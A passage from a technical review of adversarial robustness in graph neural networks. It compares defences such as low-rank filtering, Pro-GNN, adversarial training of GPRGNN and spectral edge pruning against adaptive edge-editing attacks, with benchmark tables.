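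The clearest evidence for the spectral part comes from the Polblogs dataset, whose nodes have no features to compare. With 5 per cent of the edges edited, accuracy was 73.1 per cent for the GCN, 89.1 for the low-rank filter and 93.3 for Pro-GNN without the feature term. With 25 per cent edited, the low-rank filter (48.7) was no better than the GCN (49.2), while Pro-GNN reached 63.2.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

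These tests used attacks designed for ordinary GCNs, so neither the low-rank filter nor Pro-GNN faced an attacker who knew about it. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and chose seven, including these two, for a stricter test. They adapted the attacks to each defence and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. They also retuned most of the defences for robustness and tuned the ordinary GCN in the same way.

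For attacks on the whole test set, they plotted a network's accuracy against the attacker's budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the graph. A score of zero means that using the edges gives no overall benefit across these budgets. For attacks on single nodes, they used the area under the accuracy curve. Adapting the attacks lowered these scores by 40 per cent on average. Under the adapted attacks, almost half of the defences were less robust than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust.

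The low-rank filter failed most severely, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling below 24 per cent after edits to only 2 per cent of the edges. The nine-leaf star shows why such a filter has a weak point. Its adjacency matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues, 3 and −3, so a filter of rank two keeps the whole graph. Projection onto the two eigenvectors fully preserves a change in the hub's coordinate but keeps only one ninth of a change in a leaf's coordinate. The filter blocks changes at poorly connected nodes but passes changes at hubs, and the successful attacks on it mostly connected nodes of very high degree.

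These attacks changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an ordinary GCN did. Some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN also changed the large singular values. The pattern that Entezari and colleagues found in the attacks they examined therefore does not hold for harmful edits in general. The same problem affects Pro-GNN's low-rank term and any other defence that recognises edits by a pattern the attacker can avoid.

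When the attacker tried to misclassify the whole test set at once, the attack succeeded at about the same rate on nodes of every degree. An edit between low-degree nodes changes the GCN matrix more, but the outcome also depends on the margins and on how many nodes the edit reaches.

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, since a better attack may exist. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that researchers have spent more effort on attacking the GCN than on attacking any single defence, so the robustness estimates for the defences are probably still more optimistic than those for the GCN.

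### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training changes the network's weights instead of cleaning the graph. At each step, an attack edits the graph to raise the current network's loss, and the network then trains on the edited graph. Gosch and colleagues found a flaw in earlier tests of this method. In the usual setting, the test nodes and their edges are present during training, so a defender can store the clean graph and use it in place of any later graph. This gives perfect robustness to edits made after training, with no loss of accuracy, but it does not work for new nodes.

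The earlier method had a milder form of the same flaw. It first trained a network on the clean graph, then used that network's predictions as extra labels for the unlabelled nodes, including the test nodes. On Cora, these extra labels accounted for most of the reported improvement, and adversarial training without them could reduce robustness. One flexible network achieved almost perfect robustness by memorising which features went with which label.

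Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of the training graph. They also limited how many edits the attacker could make at each node, usually to half the node's degree. With only a total limit, an attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. A graph neural network trained against such attacks on a small social network learned to almost ignore the edges.

Their most robust model was GPRGNN, which first computes a vector for each node from its own features. If H is the matrix of these vectors, the scores are

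(γ_0 I + γ_1 P + γ_2 P² + … + γ_K P^K) H,

with P the GCN matrix and learned coefficients γ_k. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer in per cent. The attacker could make edits equal to 25 per cent of the test nodes' edges, with or without the limit per node. Soft Median, an existing defence, replaces the weighted average over neighbours with a form of median.

| Network | Training | No attack | Attack with limit per node | Attack with total limit only |
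|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN | adversarial | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | ordinary | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

The GCN and GPRGNN use the same propagation matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is 1 before and after every attack, yet their accuracy under the first attack ranges from 45.3 to 70.1 per cent. Training the GCN differently raised its accuracy by 11 points, and training a network with adjustable coefficients raised accuracy by 19. Each attack was adapted to the network under test by following its gradients.

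The coefficients partly explain this. By the earlier bound, a polynomial filter changes by at most |γ_1| + 2|γ_2| + … + K|γ_K| times ‖P − P'‖. If the absolute coefficients sum to 1, this factor is the average number of propagation steps. It is 2 for a two-layer GCN without activations and 0 for a network that uses only each node's own features. Adversarial training can lower the factor by moving weight towards γ_0, but if it moves too much, the network no longer benefits from the graph.

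GPRGNN still seems to use the graph on Cora after adversarial training. Its accuracy under the two attacks was 70.0 and 66.3 per cent, while Kipf and Welling's network without a graph reached 55.1 per cent with the same number of labelled papers per class. The comparison is inexact because the data splits differed and Gosch and colleagues also trained on predicted labels for unlabelled nodes, which would probably help a network without a graph too.

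The choice of filter matters even among low-pass filters, which keep patterns that vary little between neighbours and weaken the others. Chang and colleagues argued in 2021 that not all low-pass filters are robust, using what Mafi and colleagues describe as a matrix-perturbation analysis. Gosch and colleagues found that, after adversarial training, the fixed filters of the GCN and APPNP were almost equally accurate under the attack with a limit per node, at 56.2 and 56.4 per cent, while GPRGNN's learned filter was about 14 percentage points more accurate.

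Adversarial training also works when linked nodes often belong to different classes. On Squirrel, the attack with a per-node limit reduced the GCN's accuracy from 42.0 to 15.8 per cent, but the adversarially trained GPRGNN's only from 37.8 to 33.8. A defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes would be a poor choice for such a graph. But the protection depends on the attack used in training. On Citeseer, GPRGNN did best against each kind of attack when it had trained on that kind.

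### Pruning edges by a spectral score

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, returned to cleaning the graph. The method trains a GCN and links each node to the nodes with the most similar embeddings. It then finds patterns of node values that vary strongly across the original edges but little across these new links. An original edge scores highly if its ends have very different values in these patterns, and the method removes the highest-scoring 20 per cent of edges.

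Wang tested the method on Citeseer with an attack that adds edges between nodes of different classes.

| Added edges | Accuracy on the original graph | Accuracy on the pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| 14.9%, the most this attack could add | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The attack barely changes accuracy on the pruned graph, but even before the attack, that accuracy is only as high as on the original graph after the strongest attack. At attack levels of 5 and 10 per cent, accuracy is still higher on the original graph. At the maximum level, it is 0.1 points higher on the pruned graph, a difference of one paper in the standard test set of 1,000.

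The attack was also weak. It lowered the GCN's accuracy by at most 2.2 points, whereas an attack with a smaller budget of 10 per cent lowered it by 17 points in the Citeseer tests by Gosch and colleagues. Wang chose the edges using the GCN trained on the original graph and added the same edges to both graphs, so the experiment did not test an attack designed for the pruned graph. The score uses eigenvectors but mainly measures whether linked nodes have similar embeddings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the eigenvalues of P.

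### Changing only the normalisation

The evaluations of these defences do not test whether degree normalisation itself makes a network robust. In the closest comparison, by Zhang and colleagues and described earlier, the normalised network lost far less accuracy than the unnormalised one on Cora but far more on MUTAG. The attack used there ignored the trained weights, and the results of Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that an attack designed for each network could change which one loses more accuracy.

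A stricter test would keep the architecture fixed, tune the step size and weight decay separately for each propagation matrix, and attack every trained network using its own gradients. It would also report margins relative to the norms of the weights, because W can absorb a constant factor in P. Dividing A + I by its largest eigenvalue would be a useful control. The result has the same largest eigenvalue as the GCN matrix but does not adjust for individual node degrees, so the largest eigenvalue could not explain a difference in results between the two.

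Such a test could also include Abbahaddou's proposal to normalise the adjacency matrix by measures of each node's position in the whole graph, such as PageRank, instead of by its degree. Because PageRank depends on the rest of the graph, editing an edge can then change the weights of edges far from its endpoints, which does not happen under degree normalisation.
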